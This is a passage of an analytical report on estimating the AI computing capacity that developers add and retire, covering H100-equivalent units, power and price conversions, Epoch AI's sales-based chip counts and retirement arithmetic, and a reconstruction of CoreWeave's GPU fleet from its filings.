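# Tracking net compute capacity added and retired by AI developers

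## How compute capacity is counted

Compute capacity is the amount of calculation that a stock of AI chips can perform in a given time. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in a data centre. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta add chips every quarter by buying them or renting them from cloud companies. Some older chips fail, and owners scrap, sell or repurpose others. Net capacity added is the capacity gained minus the capacity lost. It is hard to establish because companies announce what they add but say little about what they remove.

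Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell either, so most public totals are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers have sold, and *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among the companies that own them. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out how much capacity five leading developers can use.

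Forecasters want estimates of compute capacity because chips limit how much research and training a developer can do and how many customers it can serve. Governments often have a narrower reason. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that American policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Showing this requires an estimate of total supply. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues more broadly that officials debating tighter export controls should know how much compute Chinese developers need.

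### The basic account

An account of capacity works like an account of any other stock of equipment. For one holder over one period:

closing stock = opening stock + gross additions − retirements + transfers in − transfers out

The installed stock is the capacity installed and able to run on a given date, whether busy or idle. Gross additions are all the capacity brought into the account before any subtractions. Chips that arrive in working order from another holder are recorded as transfers in, so that they enter the account only once. A retirement is the permanent removal of capacity from service through failure, replacement, scrapping or destruction. Net additions are the installed stock at the end of the period minus the installed stock at the start.

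Transfers of capacity between companies cancel out in a worldwide total, but for a single company they can exceed all other changes. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis that Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents (a unit explained below). That capacity moved from SpaceX's own AI lab to Anthropic without anyone installing or scrapping a chip. Second-hand sales work the same way. A cloud company that sells its old GPUs reduces its own stock, but an analyst who counts such sales as retirements will subtract chips that are still running elsewhere.

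Repurposing changes what capacity is used for, such as from training new models to serving users, while the chips stay in service. It does not appear in the formula, and whether it matters depends on whose capacity the analyst is counting. Meta, for instance, uses AI chips both for Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division, and for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. If Meta moves a cluster from advertising to the lab, the company's total stock stays the same, but the cluster counts as a transfer in when the lab is tracked alone.

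### From order to removal

A chip is ordered, delivered, installed, supplied with power, run or left idle, and eventually removed. Analysts have counted chips at nearly all of these stages, and their totals differ by much more than rounding error.

Most figures below are in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

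Counting orders and plans gives the largest totals. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one Google site in Nebraska, puts the site's current capacity at 199,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and projects 904,000 for the third quarter of 2028. Only the current figure belongs in a count of installed capacity.

Sales data record chips at delivery. Vendors such as Nvidia recognise revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a server assembler rather than a data centre. Chips then spend time in transit, storage or installation. Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, most likely about one, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. Faults can lengthen this lag. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems reportedly waited months to run them because the racks overheated.

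Because the stock of chips grows so fast, even a one-quarter delay between delivery and operation has a large effect on the count. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and every chip takes *L* years to start operating, the share of delivered chips in operation is roughly *g* to the power of −*L*. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. At that pace, a one-quarter lag leaves about 76% of delivered capacity in operation, and a two-quarter lag leaves about 58%. Google's stock grew faster than the world's, and Epoch AI estimates that the company owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 3.42 million in operation. The difference is about as large as all the capacity Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab.

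Installed chips can also sit unused for lack of electricity, and even chips with power may be idle. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as "used" whenever the developer has it available, and does not model how heavily the developer uses it. This is sensible for counting capacity, but it means the figure doesn't measure how much computation was done.

ChinaTalk estimated China's stock of AI chips from the amount of work they do. It estimated that China's AI services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so the services need about 431,000 H100e in place. Training adds about 128,000, for a total near 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of all the chips in China are operating at a given moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online, which raised the estimate fivefold to 2.8 million. The 20% comes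 from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. At the ends of ChinaTalk's own range, 10% and 30%, the estimate would be about 5.6 million or 1.9 million. A colleague's tally of shipments and other supply gave 2.7 million, but the 20% assumption is so uncertain that this agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

Removal is the stage with the least evidence. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from its sales totals because, it argues, growth makes old chips a small share of all chips. Strictly speaking, its cumulative figure is therefore a sum of gross additions, not a count of the chips still installed.

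### Owner, operator and user

The owner of a chip holds title to it, the operator runs the machines and the building, and the user decides what the chip computes. Google is the owner, operator and user of much of its equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's ownership data credits rented capacity to the cloud company, so it shows very little capacity for either developer, although both are among the largest users in the world.

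The chain can include more parties than these. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. Joint ventures and outside investors own part of some data centres that are commonly known by a technology company's name, and Epoch AI attributes these informally, without legal or financial criteria. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) observes that customers can reach many large systems remotely through cloud services, so a machine's location does not show who uses it.

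Estimating how much compute a developer uses from how much its parent company owns usually takes some guesswork. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 3.42 million H100e that Google had in operation. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business in 2025. DeepMind's models also run inside that business, and Epoch AI guesses that they use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%. This gives 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million. Google's total at the same date is therefore 4.98 million H100e by ownership and delivery, 3.42 million by operation, and 1.58 million by use in frontier AI and basic research. Epoch AI's usage figure for OpenAI at that date is 1.74 million. Google's ownership figure is almost three times as large, but DeepMind's usage figure is slightly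 smaller, and the uncertainty is too wide to rank the two developers by use.

Adding owners' totals to users' totals counts the same chips twice. For example, a chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents belongs in Amazon's total as owner and in Anthropic's as user, but a world total must include it only once.

### Units

The same chips give very different figures depending on the unit used to count them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, in the second quarter of 2022. Those chips amounted to about 71,000 H100e, had a combined rated power of 91 MW, and sold for about $2.7 billion.

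A plain chip count is the easiest figure to check against a delivery note or a row of racks. But it counts an A100 the same as any of its successors, so it can fall while capacity rises.

Companies report in money, which needs the most conversion to measure compute. Prices differ by buyer. Google gets its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom and does not pay Nvidia's margin, so a dollar spent on TPUs buys a different amount of computing than a dollar spent on GPUs. Prices also change over time. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, so a company with a flat budget would still have added about 50% more capacity each year than the year before. A chip's price also excludes the cost of servers, networks and buildings.

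Power is a popular measure of capacity because developers and utilities disclose it, but the term can refer to at least four quantities, each including the one before. An H100 chip is rated at 700 W. In Epoch AI's model, its share of the power of a complete server, with processors, storage and connections, is 1,275 W. Switches and other equipment outside the server raise that to 1,453 W. This is the IT power, meaning the peak electrical power of the computing equipment without cooling. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

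Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity entering the site reached the computing equipment. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for a data centre at peak operation, which brings facility power per H100 to about 2,030 W, nearly three times the chip's rating. Epoch AI's own rule of thumb, that a site draws roughly twice the combined rating of its chips, looks low for H100s at peak. Across the 96 sites in its data-centre database, Epoch AI estimates 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. It says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a power figure derived from an electricity bill would be lower still.

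A headline figure such as "one gigawatt" is therefore hard to interpret. One gigawatt of facility power at a PUE of 1.4 can run about 490,000 H100s, while one gigawatt of IT power can run about 690,000. If the IT power runs GB200s instead, the capacity is about 1.2 million H100e. The unit also affects how fast capacity appears to grow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year because the newly added chips were more efficient.

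H100e accounts for differences between chip generations better than the other units do. The calculation divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU comes to about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 to about 0.66. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

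But this is a specification on paper that doesn't account for how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of that memory, how well chips communicate with each other or how good the software is. The H100 and H200, for example, both count as 1 H100e. According to the think tank IFP, they contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more and better memory, which makes it superior at inference, the running of a finished model. Nvidia's financial reporting combines the two, so an analyst who wants to count memory instead has to model the split, as Epoch AI does. Software can also improve inference performance on the same hardware, and *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes continuous gains of this kind.

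Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For inference, it published a separate measure in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. The index assumes that each request has about 262,000 tokens (fragments of text) already in memory and some 1,000 new ones to process. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, held 50% of the world's peak 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for agents. The index is also a model, and it doesn't account for how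 mature the software is. In a check with one large model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the index implied.

### A replacement at constant power

The units diverge most when new chips replace old ones. Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s, cannot get more electricity, and swaps them for GB200s. Epoch AI assigns each H100 1,453 W of IT power and 1 H100e, and each GB200 2,090 W and 2.53 H100e. The H100s use 14.53 MW, which is enough for about 6,950 GB200s, or about 17,600 H100e. The last row of the table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, about $30,700 for an H100 bought in 2023 and about $37,200 for a GB200.

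| Unit | Before (H100) | After (GB200) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | about 6,950 | about −3,050 |
| IT power | 14.5 MW | 14.5 MW | none |
| H100e | 10,000 | about 17,600 | about +7,600 |
| Purchase price of the chips | about $310 million | about $260 million | about −$50 million |

The same event therefore counts as a contraction, no change or a 76% expansion, depending on the unit. In H100e, the basic account has an opening stock of 10,000, gross additions of 17,600, retirements of 10,000 and a closing stock of 17,600. An analyst who saw the purchase but missed the removal would put the closing stock at 27,600, or 57% too high. That figure would be correct if the operator had found another 14.5 MW and kept the H100s running, and the purchase records would be the same in both cases. The arithmetic also assumes that the old hall can house and cool the new racks, which may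 not be possible without rebuilding.

The Omaha site appears to be a real example of this, at least in projections. Epoch AI projects that its IT power will rise from 237 to 395 MW by 2028, an increase of two-thirds, while its capacity grows four and a half times. If the new chips used only the additional 158 MW, they would have to supply about 4,460 H100e per megawatt, against roughly 1,210 for a GB200. More likely, Epoch AI expects newer chips to take over much of the power that the present ones use, in which case the net figure includes a large retirement even though it shows only growth.

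For a fleet that serves users, H100e may understate how much capacity is gained by replacing older chips. In Epoch AI's model, an H200 draws the same server power as an H100, and a GB300 draws about 6% more than a GB200. At constant power, about 6,560 GB300s would replace 10,000 H200s. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations would rise by a factor of about 1.7. The Inference Performance Index rates one GB300 at eight H200s, so for agents the factor would be about 5.2. If the GB300s reached only half their modelled throughput, as in the Kimi K3 check, and the H200s reached all of theirs, the factor for agents would still be 2.6.

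## Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips from sales

Epoch AI produces the broadest public count of AI chips. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon have sold, in most cases by dividing revenue by price, and adds them up in H100e. This total measures gross additions, so estimating the installed stock requires further assumptions about how long chips last and how long after sale they are switched on.

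### From revenue to chips

Nvidia is the largest seller, and its sales are the best documented. It reports revenue for its Data Center division every quarter, split into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI uses only the Compute part, 80–85% of the division's revenue in recent years, because Networking covers cables, switches and similar equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the one ending January 2025.

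The next step is to split each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a consistent breakdown, so Epoch AI's researchers reconstruct one from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They then divide by an average price:

chips sold = Compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of revenue ÷ average price

Prices are the weakest input because Nvidia has no public price list for its current chips and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a range of $10,000–15,000 for an A100, $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 bought in 2024, and $33,000–42,000 for a GB200. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so a little of its Compute revenue comes from parts other than GPUs.

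For example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from Blackwell, then its new chip generation, in the three months to 26 January 2025. At $37,200 each, the middle of the GB200 price range, that is about 296,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't line up with calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. About 71% of this one's days were in 2024, so about 211,000 of the GPUs fall in the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's table gives about 201,000, which comes from the full model, where price is a range.

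The same $11 billion would have bought 333,000 GPUs at the bottom of the price range and 262,000 at the top. Adding up many quarters does little to cancel an error in the assumed price, because the same assumption applies to all of them.

### Designers that disclose less

Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue because Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% came from custom chips, and Google accounted for perhaps $12 billion of that. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its components and an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. By this estimate, a seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy.

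The assumed split between chip models can affect the estimate of total computing power more than the revenue does. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about when Google had moved from each TPU generation to the next. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their combined computing power rose by 36% because the new estimate included more chips from newer, faster generations.

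Epoch AI had no usable revenue figure for Amazon's Trainium2, so it first inferred the number of chips from satellite images and company statements about two large data centres, and arrived at 2.5 million. Amazon then announced in February 2026 that it had "landed" over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times as high, even though two of the largest Trainium2 sites were under observation. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number, which removed about 730,000 H100e from the world total.

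The evidence for the other companies varies. Epoch AI models AMD's sales much as it does Nvidia's, based on AMD's statement that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 800,000. Its worldwide count leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI guesses that everything it leaves out adds up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

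### The check against Nvidia's own numbers

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped a total of 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so by the usual definition the Blackwell total is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

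| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | about 11.6 million | about 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row counts every Blackwell as 2.53 H100e. The model's overcount of Hoppers nearly offsets its undercount of Blackwells in the number of chips, but not in H100e, because Blackwells are more powerful. Epoch AI says the gap may exist because the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, because Blackwell prices are lower than assumed, or because cheaper Blackwell versions sold well. Some of those versions are less powerful, so if they sold well, the gap in H100e would be smaller than the table suggests.

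The Hopper row is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI set its price assumptions partly to match Nvidia's disclosure. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its Nvidia code in January 2026, the corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had apparently shipped. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to almost where it had been. Huang's revenue figure also fits poorly. He put Hopper sales at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, whereas Epoch AI's reconstruction has about $126 billion of Hopper revenue and needs a price near $30,000 to reach the right number of chips. Rounding could explain some of the gap. The Blackwell row better shows how far off the method can be for a chip whose sales Nvidia hasn't disclosed, and an error of 15% is respectable for an estimate of this sort.

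### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when the database launched in January 2026, put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e, with a combined chip rating of over 10 GW. Epoch's later documentation gives about 20 million, of which customers bought more than 10 million in 2025. The higher figure appears to run to the end of 2025 and the lower one to about September. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by designer, shows that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total. All designers together therefore sold about 4.5 million that quarter, which accounts for most of the difference between Epoch's two figures.

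Epoch AI has since updated the database, and its overview page, *AI chips*, lists the last update as 24 November 2026. If quarterly sales had kept growing from 4.5 million at the rate described below, the cumulative total would have passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation, but one later data point fits it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025.

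A growth rate for computing capacity can refer to the stock or to the yearly additions. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that total available capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). But Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, describes a trend fitted to the amount of compute sold each quarter, so the figure is a growth rate for gross additions rather than the stock.

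If additions have grown at a constant rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at that rate too, but the two rates differ when growth in additions speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI now finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year averaged the surge and the slower period. After such a slowdown, the total keeps growing faster than additions for a while because it is still small relative to them.

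### Two treatments of retirement

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales database, but it did subtract them in an earlier estimate that covered only Nvidia and ran to the end of 2024.

The older method started from a list of the GPUs in known AI data centres. Epoch AI valued those GPUs at prices that fell by 30% a year and compared the total with Nvidia's revenue. The known sites accounted for about 20% of that revenue, so Epoch AI scaled up the GPU counts to match it, assuming that the unknown sites had the same mix of GPU models. It then removed chips as they reached the end of their lives. It assumed that lifetimes were normally distributed with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5, a compromise between two studies of GPU failures that suggested about 3 and 9 years.

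This gave a stock of 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 4 million H100e, growing 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI then repeated the calculation with mean lives of 3 and 9 years:

| Mean life | Stock (16-bit operations per second) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.3× |
| 5 years | 4 × 10²¹ | 2.3× |
| 9 years | 4 × 10²¹ | 2.3× |

Tripling the assumed chip lifetime did not change the growth rate, but it changed the level by between 10% and 40%. The range is wide because the figures are rounded to one digit.

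The published series by chip generation may not include the deduction. Data centres installed Nvidia's Pascal chips in 2017 and 2018, and their capacity in Epoch AI's table stays at exactly 2.2 × 10¹⁸ from mid-2018 to the end of 2024. With the stated distribution of lifetimes, about nine-tenths of it should have gone by then. Pascal's capacity is far too small to affect the total, but the older estimate may be closer to a gross count than its description suggests.

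### Why fast growth makes retirements small

The insensitivity to lifetime follows from the arithmetic of growth. Suppose that gross additions grow by a factor *g* every year and that every chip leaves service exactly *L* years after it arrives. The chips that retire this year are the ones added *L* years ago, when additions were smaller by a factor of *g* multiplied by itself *L* times. Therefore:

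retirements ÷ gross additions = g^(−L)

With *g* = 3.3 and *L* = 3, retirements are 2.8% of additions. With *g* = 1.3 and *L* = 5, they are 27%, even though each chip lasts two years longer. Under steady growth, the same fraction applies to the running totals, so a database that ignores retirement overstates the stock by a constant proportion. When Epoch AI changed the lifetime, its growth rate stayed the same because the change multiplied every year's stock by the same number.

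Chips don't all last equally long, however. They can also fail at random. Suppose that a constant fraction *d* of the installed stock fails for good each year, whatever its age, and that the stock grows at a continuous rate *r*, the natural logarithm of *g*. If the stock is *S*, retirements are *dS* a year. Additions have to replace those and also supply the growth *rS*, so they come to (*r* + *d*)*S*. The ratio is:

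retirements ÷ gross additions = d ÷ (r + d)

The table compares the two formulas for the same average life, setting *d* to 1 divided by that life.

| Growth of additions per year | Fixed life, 3 years | Fixed life, 5 years | Random failure, mean 3 years | Random failure, mean 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 2.8% | 0.3% | 22% | 14% |
| 2.5× | 6.4% | 1.0% | 27% | 18% |
| 1.3× | 46% | 27% | 56% | 43% |

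If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years on average, retirements are 1% of additions when every chip lasts exactly five years and 18% when chips fail at random. Random failure leads to more retirements because some new chips fail straight away, and most chips in a fast-growing stock are new. The usual claim that growth makes retirement negligible therefore also depends on chips lasting for years before they retire.

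A normal distribution of lifetimes falls in between. For a mean life *m* and standard deviation *s*, the fixed-life share g^(−m) rises by a factor of e^(r²s²/2), because the chips that die early come from later and larger purchases. With Epoch AI's older figures (*g* = 2.3, *m* = 5, *s* = 1.5), the share rises by a factor of 2.2, from 1.6% to 3.4%. The share is about 16% for a mean of 3 years, after correcting for the few chips that the curve gives a negative life, and about 0.1% for a mean of 9 years. Starting from 3.9 × 10²¹, these shares give stocks of 3.4 and 4.0 × 10²¹ in the two tests, which round to the values Epoch AI reported.

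Real fleets probably combine the patterns, losing a few chips at every age and then many when the owner replaces the hardware. Permanent random losses should be well below the 20% a year in the last column, because the failure studies behind the five-year mean counted faults that technicians could often repair. As an illustration, if 2% of chips fail permanently each year and the owner removes the survivors after five years, retirements equal about 3% of additions at 2.5-fold growth.

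### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that growth has been steady for at least as long as a chip lasts, which it hasn't. Using actual past sales avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, sales were about 283,000 H100e in 2022 and 1.29 million in 2023. If the world stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, sales that year were about 13.3 million. If every chip lasted exactly three years, the 2022 chips would have retired in 2025. They equal 2.1% of that year's additions, close to the formula's result. Even if every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 had left service by the end of 2025, the cumulative total would be too high by only about 1.6 million H100e, or 8%. Random losses among newer chips would add to that error.

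The sales database starts in 2022, so it omits the GPUs that Nvidia sold earlier. In the older Nvidia estimate, those came to roughly 400,000 H100e at the start of 2022. Any that still run are missing from the world total, which offsets a small part of the overcount from retirements that Epoch AI doesn't subtract.

When growth in additions slows, retirements catch up after a delay. If additions stopped growing, retirements would keep rising for *L* years, because they reflect the smaller purchases made *L* years earlier, until they equalled additions. The formula with *g* = 1 puts retirements at 100% of additions, which is right only after *L* years of flat sales. An analyst who kept using the cumulative total would overstate the stock by more each year over that period, and would still see growth once the stock had stopped growing.

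Chip lifetimes also depend partly on business decisions, but the formulas treat them as fixed. A company short of electricity may remove working chips early to make room for better ones, and is most likely to do so when demand is growing fastest. Ownership is concentrated enough that such decisions could noticeably change the world total. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the capacity it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them shortened its replacement cycle by a year, it could retire two years' worth of purchases in a single year.

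Retirements are a larger share of additions when capacity is measured in electrical power rather than H100e, because power grows more slowly. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by a third, as OpenAI's figures for power and compute imply for its own fleet, electrical power grows about 1.9-fold. With a three-year chip life, retirements would then be 6% of additions in H100e but 15% in megawatts. Leaving out retirements therefore causes a larger error in estimates of how much electricity new data centres need than in estimates of computing power.

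### Resold, unsold and waiting chips

Resale doesn't inflate a count based on designers' revenue. Nvidia is paid once for each GPU, and a later sale from a cloud company to a smaller one never appears in its accounts. A count based on data centres can include the same GPU twice, at its original site and at the buyer's. In its older estimate, Epoch AI removed a site's GPUs when it learned that new ones had replaced them, but closures attract less publicity than openings, and it acknowledged that some double counting was likely.

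It limited the effect of resale with the same arithmetic as above. If chips stay with their first owner for three years and the total grows 2.3-fold a year, the chips old enough for resale are at most 1 ÷ 2.3³ of the total, or one-twelfth. At 1.3-fold growth the limit would be 46%, too high to be of much use. In that estimate, resale probably caused an error smaller than one-twelfth, because scaling to Nvidia's revenue fixed total spending. Counting a second-hand A100 in a new data centre would mainly have attributed some of that spending to the A100 instead of newer models.

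Whether a count includes unsold chips depends on where in the supply chain they are counted. Epoch AI excludes GPUs that Nvidia has made but not delivered, but for TPUs it counts what Broadcom has produced. Amazon's term "landed" could mean delivered or already running. The world total therefore combines chips counted at slightly different stages. A count of production can also include chips that nobody ever uses. For example, Intel wrote off $361 million of inventory related to its Gaudi AI chips in mid-2025.

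Cambricon's annual report shows how easy it is to confuse production with sales. The company made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Its reported growth rates imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI takes the 25,000 to be data-centre chips and the other 14,000 sold to be small chips for other devices. But if both figures cover all of Cambricon's products, the company may have sold 14,000 units made in earlier years. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 data-centre chips support Epoch AI's reading. The ambiguity affects only a tiny amount of computing power here, but it would matter for a larger chip designer.

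Deployment lag is the largest of these errors for any estimate of what is running. A one-quarter lag removes the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, nearly three times the 1.6 million that would be removed if every chip from 2022 and 2023 had retired. Epoch AI's older Nvidia estimate was also more sensitive to lag than to retirement. It used a lag of three months, and testing lags of one and six months gave a stock of 3 to 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, a wider range than changing the average chip life from three years to nine. Growth stayed between 2.3- and 2.4-fold a year across these lags.

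## CoreWeave's fleet reconstructed from its filings

CoreWeave discloses more about its fleet than most chip owners do. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, and its customers include AI developers such as OpenAI. Most of its chips come from Nvidia. It has published GPU counts for the ends of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it reports the power of its data centres every quarter. These figures are all totals at the end of a period, so an analyst has to infer gross additions and retirements from the changes between them.

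### The disclosed figures

CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published for its stock-market listing in March 2025, reports that the fleet had more than 250,000 GPUs and more than 360 MW of active power at the end of 2024. The company counts a data centre only once it receives power. It had contracts for about 1.3 GW in total at that date, most of which was not yet active.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how it divides the world's chips among owners, takes its figures for the two earlier year-ends from the same set of filings. For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power each quarter but not its GPU counts. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), for example, management reported about 590 MW, up 120 MW in three months. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* reports over 850 MW at the end of the year.

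| Date | GPUs | Active power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| End of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| End of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |
| March 2025 | not disclosed | 420 MW | – |
| June 2025 | not disclosed | 470 MW | – |
| September 2025 | not disclosed | 590 MW | – |
| End of 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW | – |

Epoch AI assumes that "active power" means IT power, excluding cooling. The numbers support this, because if 360 MW were facility power at a PUE of 1.4, each GPU would have about 1,030 W of IT power, well below the 1,275 W that Epoch AI assigns to an H100's share of its server alone.

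### Power per GPU

To turn power into chips, Epoch AI needs a figure for how much power each chip takes up. It gets one for the H100 and H200 from the changes during 2024, when CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per GPU

This figure is within about 1% of the 1,454 W that Epoch AI calculates from Nvidia's server specifications. The estimate assumes that CoreWeave retired nothing in 2024 and that nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s. Retirements would have little effect. If CoreWeave had retired 8,500 GPUs left from 2022 in 2024, freeing 5 MW, the result would be 1,436 W.

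The assumption about chip models is also slightly too strong. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave's 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* describes a fleet of mostly H100s with some H200s and GB200s. If 5% of the chips added in 2024 were GB200s, the remaining chips would average about 1,440 W, and the fleet would have about 15,000 more H100e than Epoch AI's method gives.

### Gross and net additions in 2023

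CoreWeave's fleet grew by 36,000 GPUs and 60 MW in 2023. Those are net additions. The gross figure is higher if the company also removed older chips, because new chips would have taken over the power that the old ones used:

gross power added = net rise in power + power freed by retirements

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during the year, which freed about 5 MW. On that assumption, gross additions were 65 MW, or about 44,200 H100s at 1,472 W each. CoreWeave hasn't disclosed any such retirement, and Epoch AI gives no evidence for choosing one-half in its description of the method.

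The disclosed figures allow a rough test of this share. The GPU counts give a second figure for gross additions, which is the net rise of 36,000 plus the number of GPUs retired. If the share is right, the two figures should match.

| Share of 2022 fleet retired | Gross additions from GPU counts | Gross additions from power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 40,800 |
| One-quarter | 40,250 | 42,500 |
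| One-half | 44,500 | 44,200 |
| All | 53,000 | 47,600 |

The results match when CoreWeave retires about 47% of the old fleet, very close to Epoch AI's assumption. But the match depends heavily on how the power figure for the end of 2023 was rounded. If the true figure was 68 MW, the best-fitting share would be one-third, and at 72 MW it would be 60%. The figures are also consistent with CoreWeave retiring nothing. In that case the 36,000 additional GPUs would have taken up 1,667 W each, which is too much for an H100 but would make sense if some of the active power had no chips connected to it yet.

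The 8,500 retired GPUs equal 19% of gross additions by number but about 8% by power. The low power per GPU in 2022 suggests a mix of A100s and weaker cards, including some designed for graphics. Even if all 8,500 had been A100s, they would equal only about 2,700 H100e, or 6% of the capacity added. Any that CoreWeave sold to other operators were transfers rather than retirements.

### Turning 2025's power into chips

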